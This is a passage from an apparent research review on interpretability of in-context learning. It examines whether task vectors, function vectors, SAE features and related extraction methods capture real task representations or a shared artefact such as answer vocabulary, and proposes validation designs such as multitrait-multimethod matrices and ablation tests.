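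| Task | Some of the top decoded tokens | Original vector | Rebuilt from the top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | "lesser", "wrong", "negate" | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | "Vanilla", "Copy", "Adapter" | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital cities | "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris" | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | Mostly fragments | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
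| Past tense | "received", "changed", "killed" | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | "cards", "stocks", "helmets" | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For four of the six tasks, the vectors rebuilt from 100 tokens did no better than GPT-J's 5.5% average accuracy without any vector. But the rebuilt vector for capital cities kept 70% of the original's accuracy, and the one for plurals kept half. On these two tasks, the query and the kind of answer nearly determine the answer, so an answer vocabulary could explain much of the steering.

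The scores in the last column are weaker evidence about vocabulary. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, and 50,000 probabilities are more than enough to determine almost all of them. Matching every token therefore comes close to copying the vector, including any part that has nothing to do with likely answers. Oddly, capital cities did worse with all tokens than with 100, but both scores had standard deviations of 15 to 19 points. The decoding step ignores a vector's length, so a rebuilt vector may point in the right direction but be too long or too short to steer the model well.

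The test also detects vocabulary only in the form that the model uses at its output. A vector added at layer 9 could encode "an adjective" in another form that later layers turn into words. The antonym result rules out a list of 100 words as the explanation, but not every explanation based on vocabulary.

Pairs of tasks with the same possible answers are a better test. Any word in a list could be the answer to "give the first item" or "give the last item", so a vector that encoded only the answer vocabulary would not distinguish the two tasks. When Hendel and colleagues inserted a first-item vector into a prompt whose examples called for the last item, the model usually gave the first item. Their other tests of conflicting tasks are less informative because the two tasks have different answer vocabularies, as with the past tense and the gerund.

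Todd and colleagues found further evidence of this kind by doing arithmetic with vectors for list tasks. They built a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list" from three others:

v(last, capital) = v(first, capital) + v(last, copy) − v(first, copy)

where "copy" means repeating the item unchanged. This vector gave GPT-J 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for the vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task, and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. The vectors therefore seem to have one part that selects an item and another that determines what to do with it. The selecting part can't be vocabulary, although the other part could still be "answer with a city". Composition failed on some tasks, with 7% accuracy for the antonym of the last word and 6% for its French translation.

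All four extraction methods could agree because their vectors encode an answer vocabulary rather than a rule, since each method uses texts that contain suitable answers. Agreement on naming capital cities is therefore weak evidence for a rule, but agreement on picking the first or last item in a list would be much harder to explain by vocabulary.

### What shuffled answers control for

Function vectors seem to have some protection against this problem, because Todd and colleagues selected the attention heads using prompts with shuffled answers. But these prompts keep the answer vocabulary, and without any vector, GPT-J's accuracy on them was 39.1%, compared with 5.5% on zero-shot prompts. For the largest Llama 2 model, the figures were 52.3% and 8.2%.

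These percentages exclude queries that the model gets wrong with ten intact examples, so shuffled examples provide roughly a third of the benefit of intact ones in GPT-J and nearly half in Llama 2. Shuffled prompts also show the format and the type of input, so not all of this benefit comes from the vocabulary. A list of capitals may also be enough for the model to recognise a task it already knows, in which case the vocabulary indicates the rule.

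A simplified calculation shows what the shuffled prompts remove. Suppose that a head's average output on intact prompts is the sum of three parts:

ā = c + s + r

where c is whatever the head contributes on any prompt, s reflects the set of possible answers, and r reflects the correct pairing. On shuffled prompts, the output is c + s. Patching in the intact average therefore changes the head's output by r alone. A head that carries only the answer set has r = 0, so patching it has no effect and it should not be selected.

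But the function vector is the sum of the selected heads' complete outputs, c + s + r. If s is much larger than r in those heads, most of the vector could still encode the answer set.

The selection also depends on s being the same in both kinds of prompt. A model might favor a set of answers more strongly when the examples make sense. Patching would then restore some of s as well as r, so a head that carried only vocabulary could rank highly.

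### Recognising a task and learning it

Pan and colleagues (2023) divided in-context learning into two parts. Task recognition identifies the set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", and task learning uses the examples to work out which answer goes with each input. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads that specialise in each. They used six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters and seven classification datasets, including film reviews and question types.

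A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final hidden state with that token's output vector. The output vectors of the labels in the prompt span a small subspace, and Yang and colleagues score a head for recognition by how much of its output a lies in that subspace:

recognition score = ‖Pa‖

where P is the projection onto the subspace. The learning score measures how far the head favours the correct label y\* over the wrong labels y′:

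learning score = average over y′ of a · (w_y\* − w_y′) / ‖Pa‖

where w_y is the output vector of label y. A head that raises "positive" and "negative" equally scores well on recognition and zero on learning.

Removing the top 3% of heads on the recognition list cut the share of predictions that were among the prompt's labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply too. Removing the top 3% on the learning list cut accuracy by about 30%, but most predictions were still valid labels.

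The first result partly follows from how Yang and colleagues chose the heads, since heads that write labels into the output are likely to matter for producing labels. Changing the prompts gives a more independent check. When the researchers scrambled the letters in the example texts so that there was no sensible mapping to learn, removing the learning heads made little difference, but removing the recognition heads still did a lot of damage. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads they had identified with the original labels did much less damage.

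They then summed the outputs of each group's heads at the final token to build a vector, and added that vector to zero-shot prompts. Vectors from recognition heads restored classification accuracy to the level the models reached with examples, while vectors from learning heads helped less. The model evidently already encodes that "I like this movie" is positive, so once it has the set of labels it can output the right one.

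We should expect this difference from any method that produces one vector per task. The correct label depends on the review, so a fixed push towards "positive" helps on some reviews and hurts on others. Summing over many prompts cancels most of these pushes but keeps the shared signal to answer with a label. A fixed vector can contain a mapping only as an instruction that later layers apply to each query. The learning score would not detect such an instruction because it measures only a head's direct effect on the labels.

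The order reversed when the researchers asked for short film reviews with a particular sentiment and had a language model rate them, with vectors from learning heads doing much better than those from recognition heads. This task has no fixed set of labels, and the same push towards a sentiment suits the whole text. The researchers note that the task is fairly simple and that GPT wrote the sample reviews.

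Much of what function vectors encode probably comes from task recognition. Todd's ten heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, and the same ten are used for every task. In both respects they resemble recognition heads, which attend to the example labels and are similar across datasets. Learning heads attend more to the query and vary more between datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that task vectors work mainly through recognition. On classification tasks, extraction methods would then agree even if no vector stored a rule, because any vector that gave the model the right set of labels would succeed. Yang's conclusion is harder to apply to antonyms, which have no small set of labels to recognise.

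### A single distilled example

Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector works as a single representative example, which the model forms by combining the examples in the prompt. If so, the vector contains evidence about the task, and the later layers still have to infer the rule, much as they would from the one example "hot → cold".

They derive this from a transformer with linear attention, a simplified form that omits the usual softmax step. Each task is a matrix W, and each example is a pair of vectors with yᵢ = Wxᵢ. In outline:

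1. Earlier research showed that one layer of such a model can estimate W from n examples as Ŵ = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ. Its prediction for a query x is then (1/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x), an average of the example answers weighted by how similar each example's input is to the query.
2. Dong and colleagues put a blank token between each input and its answer to represent the arrow. They prove that training has solutions in which the first layer fills the arrow with weighted sums of the inputs and answers, x̄ = Σ βᵢxᵢ and ȳ = Σ βᵢyᵢ, apart from scaling.
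3. When researchers move this arrow state into a zero-shot prompt, the next layer treats x̄ and ȳ as the only example, so its estimate becomes Ŵ = ȳx̄ᵀ.

This model can predict accurately without the arrow states. They become useful if training randomly drops some tokens, because they then hold backup copies of the examples. The researchers trained small transformers and found that the weights were close to the predicted ones and that the task vectors performed about as well as a single example.

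The matrix ȳx̄ᵀ has rank one, so all its outputs lie along a single line. Dong and colleagues prove that such a matrix can map x to y and y back to x only if y = x or y = −x. They therefore predict that task vectors will fail when a prompt mixes a task with its inverse, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C", except for tasks like copying (y = x) and antonyms (roughly y = −x). They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with ten examples per prompt. The last two columns show the mixed tasks.

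| Task | Task vector, original direction | Examples, mixed | Task vector, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense to gerund | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| English to French | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Copying letters | – | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | – | 83% | 73% |

When the task mixed upper and lower case, the vector usually produced the right letter, but the case was wrong about half the time. This is the clearest failure, because the model made no mistakes when it had the examples. The French result is weaker evidence, because the model also did badly on the mixed French task when it had examples.

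However, the derivation also rules out tasks that models can do. If every output is a multiple of ȳ, the vector can't map both "a" to "A" and "b" to "B", or even copy both letters, because the answers point in different directions. Yet LLaMA converted 91% of letters to upper case with a task vector. Real models must do something with the vector that the linear model can't, so the rank-one argument does not by itself explain why mixed tasks fail.

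The vocabulary account predicts the same failures. In a mixed-case prompt, the answers include letters of both cases, so a vector that encoded only the set of answers wouldn't determine which case to use. Copying and antonyms are different because reversing either task doesn't change it. For example, "hot → cold" becomes "cold → hot", which is also an antonym pair. A vector that encoded the rule "give the opposite" would also succeed on antonyms, so the antonym result doesn't distinguish between any of the accounts.

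Comparing task vectors with real examples is a more direct test. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, a task vector in a zero-shot prompt gave 85% accuracy on grammatical tasks, while one ordinary example gave 56%. For translation, the scores were 74% and 58%. The real example did about as well as the vector only on factual knowledge. If the vector acts as an example, it must be a much clearer one than most. That is possible, because ten examples combined are less ambiguous than any one of them, but it makes this account harder to distinguish from the view that the vector encodes the task itself.

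Other measurements fit the idea that the vector is a combination of examples. Just before the best layer for injection, the final arrow draws on the answers of all the examples. When Dong and colleagues changed one example at a time, later examples affected the vector more, as their theory predicts. But these results show only how the model forms the vector, and a model that worked out a rule from the examples would also have to draw on all of them.

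If this account is right, extraction methods could agree because each captures some mixture of the example inputs and answers. No vector would need to contain a rule, since later layers could derive it from the mixture. The account works less well for vectors that don't come from examples. Davidson and colleagues extracted working function vectors from written instructions, which contain no input-answer pairs to mix, and Kharlapenko and colleagues' antonym feature is active in prose that has no list of examples before it.

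### Tasks that do not fit in one vector

The accounts so far all assume that the model's knowledge of a task fits into one vector, and differ over what the vector contains. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues question that assumption. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from how examples change the output of a single attention head:

u = wu′ + b

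Here u is the head's output with examples in the prompt, and u′ is what the output would be if the head gave them no attention. The number w is the share of the head's attention on tokens outside the examples, and b is what the head gets from the examples. If the examples take three quarters of the head's attention, w is 0.25.

This equation holds exactly for any prompt because it only splits the head's weighted average into two groups of tokens, so it is not evidence of a task representation. Empirically, w and b are stable enough across queries for their averages to work on new ones. A task operator is the set of these averages for every head, at every layer and position. The table gives accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, including two tasks that involve reversing a sequence and removing its duplicates.

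| Method | Translation | Upper case | Reversing | Removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Task vector | 49% | 95% | 9% | 9% |
| Function vector | 37% | 98% | 21% | 57% |
| In-context vector | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Task operator | 67% | 100% | 60% | 66% |
| Eight examples | 69% | 100% | 67% | 77% |

In the other three models Xiong and colleagues tested, none of the three kinds of vector exceeded 7% on reversing or 17% on removing duplicates. These failures resemble the difficulty Li and colleagues had with counting tasks. The in-context vector failed on every task in the table, although it reached 46.4% on antonyms in Saglam and colleagues' experiments. Xiong and colleagues suggest that it failed because it makes the same change at every position.

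Where the operator is applied matters a lot for the harder tasks. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, it reversed 39% of sequences when applied at every position, but only 8% when restricted to the fixed tokens of the prompt template. The template tokens were enough for translation and upper case. Methods that take one vector from the final token can therefore all fail on reversing because they leave out the same positions, and all succeed on upper case because that task doesn't need those positions.

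The operator's two parts also depend on each other. At the template tokens, applying only w or only b scored 0% on both translation and upper case, while applying both scored 67% on translation and 100% on upper case. Xiong and colleagues refitted whichever part they kept for this test. The refitted b was the average of u − u′, so it already included the average reduction in the head's usual output, but it could not scale the head's output on each new query. Adding a vector can still be enough for some tasks, since the function vector scored 95% on upper case in the same model.

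A task operator captures more of the examples' effect than the simpler methods do, but it does not show what information the examples convey. If they mainly supply a set of possible answers, the operator will reproduce that effect too, so it would agree with the simpler methods on easy tasks whether or not the model stores a rule.

### Tasks as positions in a subspace

A task could also correspond to a position in a space of a few dozen dimensions. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, first develop this idea for linear regression. Each task is a vector w of length d, but related tasks differ only along r directions:

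w = Uβ

where the r columns of U are those directions and β gives the task's position along them. If r is much smaller than d, a learner has to estimate only a few numbers from the examples.

They looked for such a subspace in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using 34 factual relations such as country to capital and 12 examples per prompt. At layer 30, near the end of the network, they found the directions in which the hidden state varied most closely with the target answers. A 73-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional hidden state accounted for 98% of this shared variation.

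The model's accuracy was 40.0% with corrupted examples and 66.0% with intact ones. Patching only the 73 dimensions from an intact run into a corrupted run raised accuracy to 60.5%, closing 78.8% of the gap. Patching the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect. Replacing the part of the model's state in the subspace made the model follow a different relation 58.8% of the time, compared with about 2–3% for a random subspace of the same size or one from an unrelated task.

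These controls show that the subspace matters for the output, but it may encode the answers rather than the tasks. Tang and colleagues estimate the subspace from the output vectors for the first tokens of the correct answers. They also patch between runs with the same query. By layer 30, the intact run on France may already contain "Paris", so patching could copy the answer. Hendel and colleagues avoid this problem by extracting their vectors with a dummy query.

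The number of dimensions supports the same conclusion. One vector for each of the 34 tasks can span at most 34 dimensions, so a 73-dimensional subspace must also include differences between queries within a task. The mismatch is larger in a second experiment, where the model had to infer from examples whether to translate English words into French or Spanish. One dimension is enough to distinguish two languages, but the same procedure selected 92 dimensions. Many of the extra dimensions probably reflect the individual words.

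Tang and colleagues have some evidence that the subspace contains more than individual answers. When they wrote the same relations in three prompt formats, states within the subspace clustered by relation and not by format, while the full states clustered weakly by both. But the answers to one relation also resemble one another (they may all be cities, or all languages), so a subspace that encoded only answers could produce the same clusters.

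The remaining dimensions sometimes matter more than the main experiment suggests. In another test, the researchers split the change that examples make to the hidden state into the parts inside and outside the subspace, then added each part separately to zero-shot runs. With 12 examples, the part inside gave about 66% accuracy and the part outside gave 58%, compared with 75% when the examples were in the prompt.

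Two extraction methods would also agree without a stored rule if their vectors acted on a subspace that encodes answers. Any two vectors that make the model answer "Paris" will change its late hidden states in similar ways, because it has to produce the same answer. Finding that both methods affect the same late subspace would therefore add little evidence beyond the fact that both produce correct answers.

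## Tests that could separate a real representation from a shared artefact

Agreement between extraction methods is informative when a shared artefact would have made the methods disagree. Psychologists faced a similar problem with questionnaires, since two of them may agree about who is anxious because both measure anxiety, or because some people say yes to every question. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to tell such explanations apart, and researchers could apply the same design to task representations.

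### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Researchers measure several traits with several methods and correlate every measurement with every other. Measurements of one trait by different methods should correlate (convergent validity), and more strongly than measurements of different traits (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses these two criteria to judge whether a set of benchmarks measures one general capability. The strictest criterion, as restated in *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), is that measurements of one trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than any two different traits measured by the same method.

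For language models, tasks take the place of traits. The entries can be cosines if all the vectors come from the same layer. Otherwise, researchers can correlate the changes that two vectors cause in the model's answer probabilities on the same prompts.

The matrix below uses invented values for two tasks and two methods. Each cell gives two cosines, the first for a pair of methods that passes the test and the second for a pair that fails.

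| | Antonyms, task vector | Plurals, task vector | Antonyms, function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurals, task vector | 0.30 / 0.85 | | |
| Antonyms, function vector | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.10 / 0.75 | |
| Plurals, function vector | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.30 / 0.85 |

The failing pair's two methods produce antonym vectors with a similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the other pair. Most of that 0.80 isn't specific to antonyms, because the failing pair's antonym and plural vectors have a similarity of 0.75 when they come from different methods and 0.85 when they come from the same one.

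These numbers come from dividing each vector's squared length into perpendicular parts. In the passing case, 10% is common to all four vectors, 20% depends on the method, 60% depends on the task, and 10% is unique to the vector. In the failing case, the shares are 75%, 10%, 5% and 10%. The cosine between two vectors is the sum of the shares they have in common, so two vectors for the same task from different methods have a cosine of 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 in the passing case and 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.80 in the failing case.

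Centring removes both the common part and the method part, so the same-task cosine becomes 0.60/0.70, or 0.86, in the passing case and 0.05/0.15, or 0.33, in the failing one. But it also forces the cosines between different tasks to be close to zero on average, so even the failing pair meets the strict criterion. Researchers should therefore report results with and without centring. If a pair fails before centring, most of its raw agreement is not about tasks, but it may still include a small shared task part.

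The matrix in *EviDial* (2026) shows how much these choices matter. The paper compares five protocols for judging whether each of nine depression symptoms can be assessed. The average correlation was 0.74 for the same symptom across protocols and 0.31 for different symptoms within a protocol. Centring the data by subtracting each participant's average changed these to 0.62 and −0.07. The uncentred averages also differed by language, at 0.84 and 0.51 for the Chinese data and 0.55 and 0.05 for the English data.

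### Adding prompt format and choosing the tasks

If all the vectors in the passing matrix came from open-ended prompts, their 60% task part could encode "antonym" or only "antonym as a free-form answer". To find out which, researchers can extract a second set of vectors from multiple-choice prompts and compare, for example, the open-ended task vector for antonyms with the multiple-choice function vector.

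If the 10% common to all the original vectors came from the open-ended format, it disappears from this comparison. The cosine is then 0.60 if the task part is the same in both formats, and 0.10 if only a sixth of it carries over. Both cases would have produced the same two-by-two matrix. Opiełka and colleagues' function vectors did badly on a one-method version of this test because they grouped by format.

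The matrix also needs tasks that share an answer vocabulary, such as "give the first item" and "give the last item", because vectors that encoded only vocabulary would pass a test that used tasks like antonyms and plurals. Even then, a good result would support the information and rule claims but not the use claim.

### When no method is already validated

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) have already applied the matrix to a different question in interpretability. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* compared ways of scoring explanations that link parts of a model to human concepts. The traits were faithfulness, meaning how much the output changes when the concept is perturbed, and readability, meaning how much the texts that activate the concept have in common. They scored 100 neurons and 100 SAE features from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, after discarding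 four scoring methods that gave unreliable results.

The remaining faithfulness scores had an average correlation of about 0.5 with one another and 0–0.3 with the readability scores. This is the hoped-for pattern, but some of the agreement came from the methods. The faithfulness scores agreed more when they perturbed the concept or measured the change in output in the same way. Two kinds of score also agreed because one tracks the token the model predicts and the other tracks the correct token, and these are usually the same in a well-trained model.

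Human ratings of the concepts provided an outside standard for readability, and the best automatic score for the readability of inputs correlated with them at 0.56. Faithfulness had no outside standard, and task vectors don't have one either.

Du and Nguyen (2023) explain in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* that researchers normally check a new measure against an established one. If none is established, low agreement could mean that one measure is invalid, or that the measures capture different aspects of the same thing. A low cosine between function vectors and in-context vectors is ambiguous in the same way.

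High agreement can mislead too. Du and Nguyen studied three measures of how much a model's hidden states differ between training runs with different random seeds. All three correlated above 0.77 in BERT, an older language model. They then tested the measures on cases where they had reason to expect a particular result. For example, failed training runs barely change the model's starting weights, so their hidden states should differ less from one another than those of successful runs. Two measures did well across these tests, but the third, SVCCA, did not.

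Researchers without a validated method can also test whether a measure behaves as the theory predicts. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026), which examines a direction that represents how good or bad an outcome is, lists this criterion as nomological validity. For instance, if a vector represents the model's estimate of the task, it should change as the examples provide more evidence. To test this, researchers need a model for which they can calculate how much evidence the examples provide.

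### Small transformers trained on known tasks

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* trains models of this kind. In one experiment, each sequence consists of rolls of a biased die, and the model has to predict the next roll without being told which die it is. Bayes' rule gives the correct probability of each die after t rolls:

Pr(k | s₁, …, sₜ) = πₖ Πᵢ pₖ(sᵢ) / Σⱼ πⱼ Πᵢ pⱼ(sᵢ)

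where πₖ is how often die k appears in training and pₖ(s) is its probability of showing face s. The researchers expressed the hidden state as a mixture of the task vectors θₖ:

hₜ ≈ μₜ + Σₖ βₜₖθₖ + ν

where μₜ is the average state at that position and ν depends on the latest roll. They fitted the weights βₜₖ, which had to be positive and sum to 1. The weights closely followed the Bayesian probabilities as the number of rolls increased, even though the fitting procedure did not use those probabilities.

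The researchers also replaced the weights with random ones and compared the model's predictions with those of the corresponding mixture of dice. The KL divergence between them fell from 0.11 to 0.03. In a second experiment, where each symbol depends on the previous one, it fell from 0.23 to 0.06. But the divergence was 0.14–0.20 when the researchers assigned the vectors to the wrong tasks or rotated them within the same plane, so the particular vectors matter, not just the plane that contains them.

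Removing parts of the hidden state had more specific effects than in most removal experiments on large models. The table shows how much the loss increased, as a percentage of what the model normally gains from context. The "new" tasks did not appear in training.

| Experiment | Task-vector subspace removed: common tasks | Task-vector subspace removed: new tasks | Perpendicular subspace removed: common tasks | Perpendicular subspace removed: new tasks |
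|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Symbol sequences | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Values above 100% mean that the intervention did more harm than erasing the benefit of context would. The researchers also found the perpendicular subspace by optimisation, though random subspaces of the same size had little effect. General damage can't explain why each removal harmed one group of tasks and left the other nearly intact.

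This result suggests that all four extraction methods may miss how a model handles new tasks. They have mostly been tested on tasks such as antonyms and capital cities, which appear many times in a language model's training data. In the small transformers, the task vectors reveal little about how the model handles a new task. The same paper reports a similar pattern in 12 pretrained models. When the researchers altered the inputs or answers of familiar word tasks in unnatural ways, the hidden states in most models were nearly perpendicular to the familiar tasks' subspace. However, the researchers did not test the effect of removing that subspace from the pretrained models.

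The paper also provides a case where an extraction method should fail. A small transformer learned to predict strings of balanced brackets hidden among other symbols. The next bracket can depend on one much earlier in the string, so no short summary of the recent symbols is enough to predict it. Averaging the hidden states for each string would still produce a vector, but at some positions nearly all the variation in the states remained after accounting for the string and its last three brackets. If an extraction method produced a clear task vector here, that vector would be an artefact.

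### Planted vectors and known concepts

Even when researchers know the tasks, they may not know how the model represents them. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, notes that if an analysis fails on a model trained on a known language, either the analysis is faulty or the model represents the language in an unexpected way. To tell which, the study ran the same analysis on artificial representations with a known structure. When the researchers placed part of one direction inside another subspace, the analysis detected the overlap in 89% of runs with 2,048 dimensions. Researchers could check the matrix of extraction methods similarly, using artificial activations that contain task, method and format parts of known size.

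Another approach is to train a model to have a task vector at a chosen layer. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* does this by adding a second term to the training loss:

loss = error with examples + error on a zero-shot prompt with the task vector inserted

Without the second term, an eight-layer transformer learned to perform the tasks from examples, but patching in a vector from any single layer gave nearly random results. Adding the term made patching work almost as well as examples, unless the chosen layer was one of the first, and left performance with examples about the same.

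These two models could serve as controls for the four extraction methods. Both can perform the tasks, but only one is known to have a compact vector at a specified layer. If all four methods produced a vector in both models, their agreement would come from the methods or the task, not from the feature that distinguishes the models. The comparison would favour Hendel's procedure, though, because the second term of the loss rewards the model for passing almost exactly the test he uses.

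In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used known concepts instead of known representations. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter, and controlled how often particular values occurred together. They then trained several types of SAE on activations from two pretrained models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

By the usual correlational measures, the features were well separated. Most responded to only one concept, although a concept was usually spread over about ten features. But steering with the best feature for one concept often changed others as well. The researchers measured selectivity as

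selectivity = |change in the target concept| / Σ |changes in unrelated concepts|

Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the SAE and the model. Selectivity divides the change in the target by the summed changes in seven to nine unrelated values, such as "past tense" and "fantasy", so even a selectivity of 0.25 means that the target changed roughly twice as much as a typical unrelated value. The researchers set features to five times their maximum activation, which may have increased the side effects.

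Steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects didn't come from interactions between features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that two features can be separate inside the model without each controlling only one concept. Two methods could therefore agree on a clean antonym feature that also affects other concepts. A steering test that counts only correct antonyms would miss the other effects.

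### Fixing the test in advance

Known-task models help detect faulty methods, but researchers can still create agreement by adjusting the layer, the strength or the number of heads until the methods match. Shan (2026) limited such adjustments in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* by fixing the candidates, controls and success criteria before examining the data for a separate confirmation stage.

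The experiment used the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and three sets of 16 items: the numbers 0–15, the letters a–p and four-digit binary strings. The operations were to give the next item, the previous item or the mirror image (so that 0 becomes 15). Shan tested whether the difference between two operations in one set could switch the operation in another:

1. Ask the model for the number after 3 and, separately, for the number before 3.
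2. Subtract the first hidden state from the second.
3. Add the difference while the model is working out the letter after "i".
4. Check whether probability moves from "j" to "h".

Shan matched each item to one five places further along, so 3 is paired with "i", which is at position 8 counting from zero. If the vector carried only the answer for 3, which is 2, it should favour "c", the letter at position 2. Copying the answer therefore doesn't explain a shift to "h".

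Each vector also had to outperform controls of the same length: 32 random vectors and a difference between the wrong pair of operations. Four dummy interventions checked that the software didn't change the output by itself.

The 36 candidates combined two wordings, three pairs of sets and six switches of operation. In the first stage, the model was accurate enough on 12 of them for testing, and five passed. In the confirmation stage, three of the six testable candidates passed. Only the switch from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, with the more explicit wording, passed both stages. Of the other four that passed the first stage, two could not be tested in the second because the model no longer performed the operations accurately enough, and two failed the statistical test.

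The surviving vector closed 55% of the gap between the two operations, with an adjusted p-value of 0.007. Random vectors closed about 3%, but the vector for the wrong operation closed 29%, so around half of the effect was not specific to the operation. Some of the rest could come from a general push towards earlier items, which would also favour "h" over "j".

Shan then repeated the test of this candidate with different software and got the same estimates. That makes a coding error less likely, but it adds no evidence from new data or another model. The advance plan was kept in private records rather than a public registry, so outsiders have to trust that it did not change.

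A study of extraction methods could use the same design, choosing the settings and the agreement threshold on one group of tasks and testing them on another. This would rule out agreement that comes from repeated tuning, but not agreement that comes from an artefact in the fixed procedure. Shan, for example, read and changed the hidden state at a single position just before the answer, as most task-vector studies do.

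### Removing what the methods found

To test the use claim in a pretrained model, researchers have to remove something from an ordinary few-shot run and see whether performance falls.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, did this for function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared these heads with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Many researchers had considered induction heads the main mechanism behind in-context learning.

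They ranked the function-vector heads using 26 tasks and tested the removals on 19 others, with ten examples per prompt. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average over the whole set of tasks, which keeps what the head usually contributes and discards what depends on the particular prompt. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads and compared the results with those from removing random heads.

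Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy much more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. The two groups overlapped little, but function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, sparing any head that ranked in the top 2% for the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still caused a large drop.

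This is better evidence for the use claim than a steering test. If the function vector worked only by activating a normally dormant pathway, removing its heads from an ordinary run should make little difference. Testing on separate tasks also makes it less likely that the heads matter only for the tasks used to select them.

But the experiment removes a head's entire prompt-specific output, and the function vector is only part of that. The heads might also carry information about the query, or a list of likely answers. A follow-up could replace each head's output with its average over all tasks, then with its average over prompts for the current task, and compare the model's accuracy. Both replacements remove information about the query, but only the first removes information about the task. The difference in accuracy would therefore show how much the task information matters, but not whether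 that information is a rule or an answer vocabulary.

The result also depends on how researchers measure ICL. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Removing most heads other than induction heads seemed to improve ICL by that measure, because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context. When Yin and Steinhardt used the same measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads except in the smaller models.

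Function-vector heads may not be the only route to in-context learning (ICL). In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 16,000 of 143,000 training steps, whereas induction heads appeared after about 1,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at around the time induction heads appeared, so the models could do some ICL before they had strong function-vector heads. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads.

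Researchers could also test agreement without steering, by removing what each method finds, first separately and then together. Suppose removing the function-vector heads lowers accuracy by 30 points, and removing the SAE features for the same task also lowers it by 30. If removing both lowers accuracy by about 30 points, that would suggest the two methods had found the same thing, while a loss of about 60 would suggest two separate contributions. A much larger loss would suggest that each partly compensates for the other's removal, a possibility that *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also raises for pairs of attention heads.

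Accuracy with both the heads and the SAE features removed would have to stay well above chance, since near chance it can't fall much further and separate contributions would look shared. A loss of 30 points could also mean that the SAE features come before the heads in a single chain, as Kharlapenko's detection features seem to come before the execution features. The two methods would then have found different steps of one process. Restoring the heads' normal output while the SAE features are still missing would distinguish these cases, because most of the lost accuracy should return if the heads come later in the chain.
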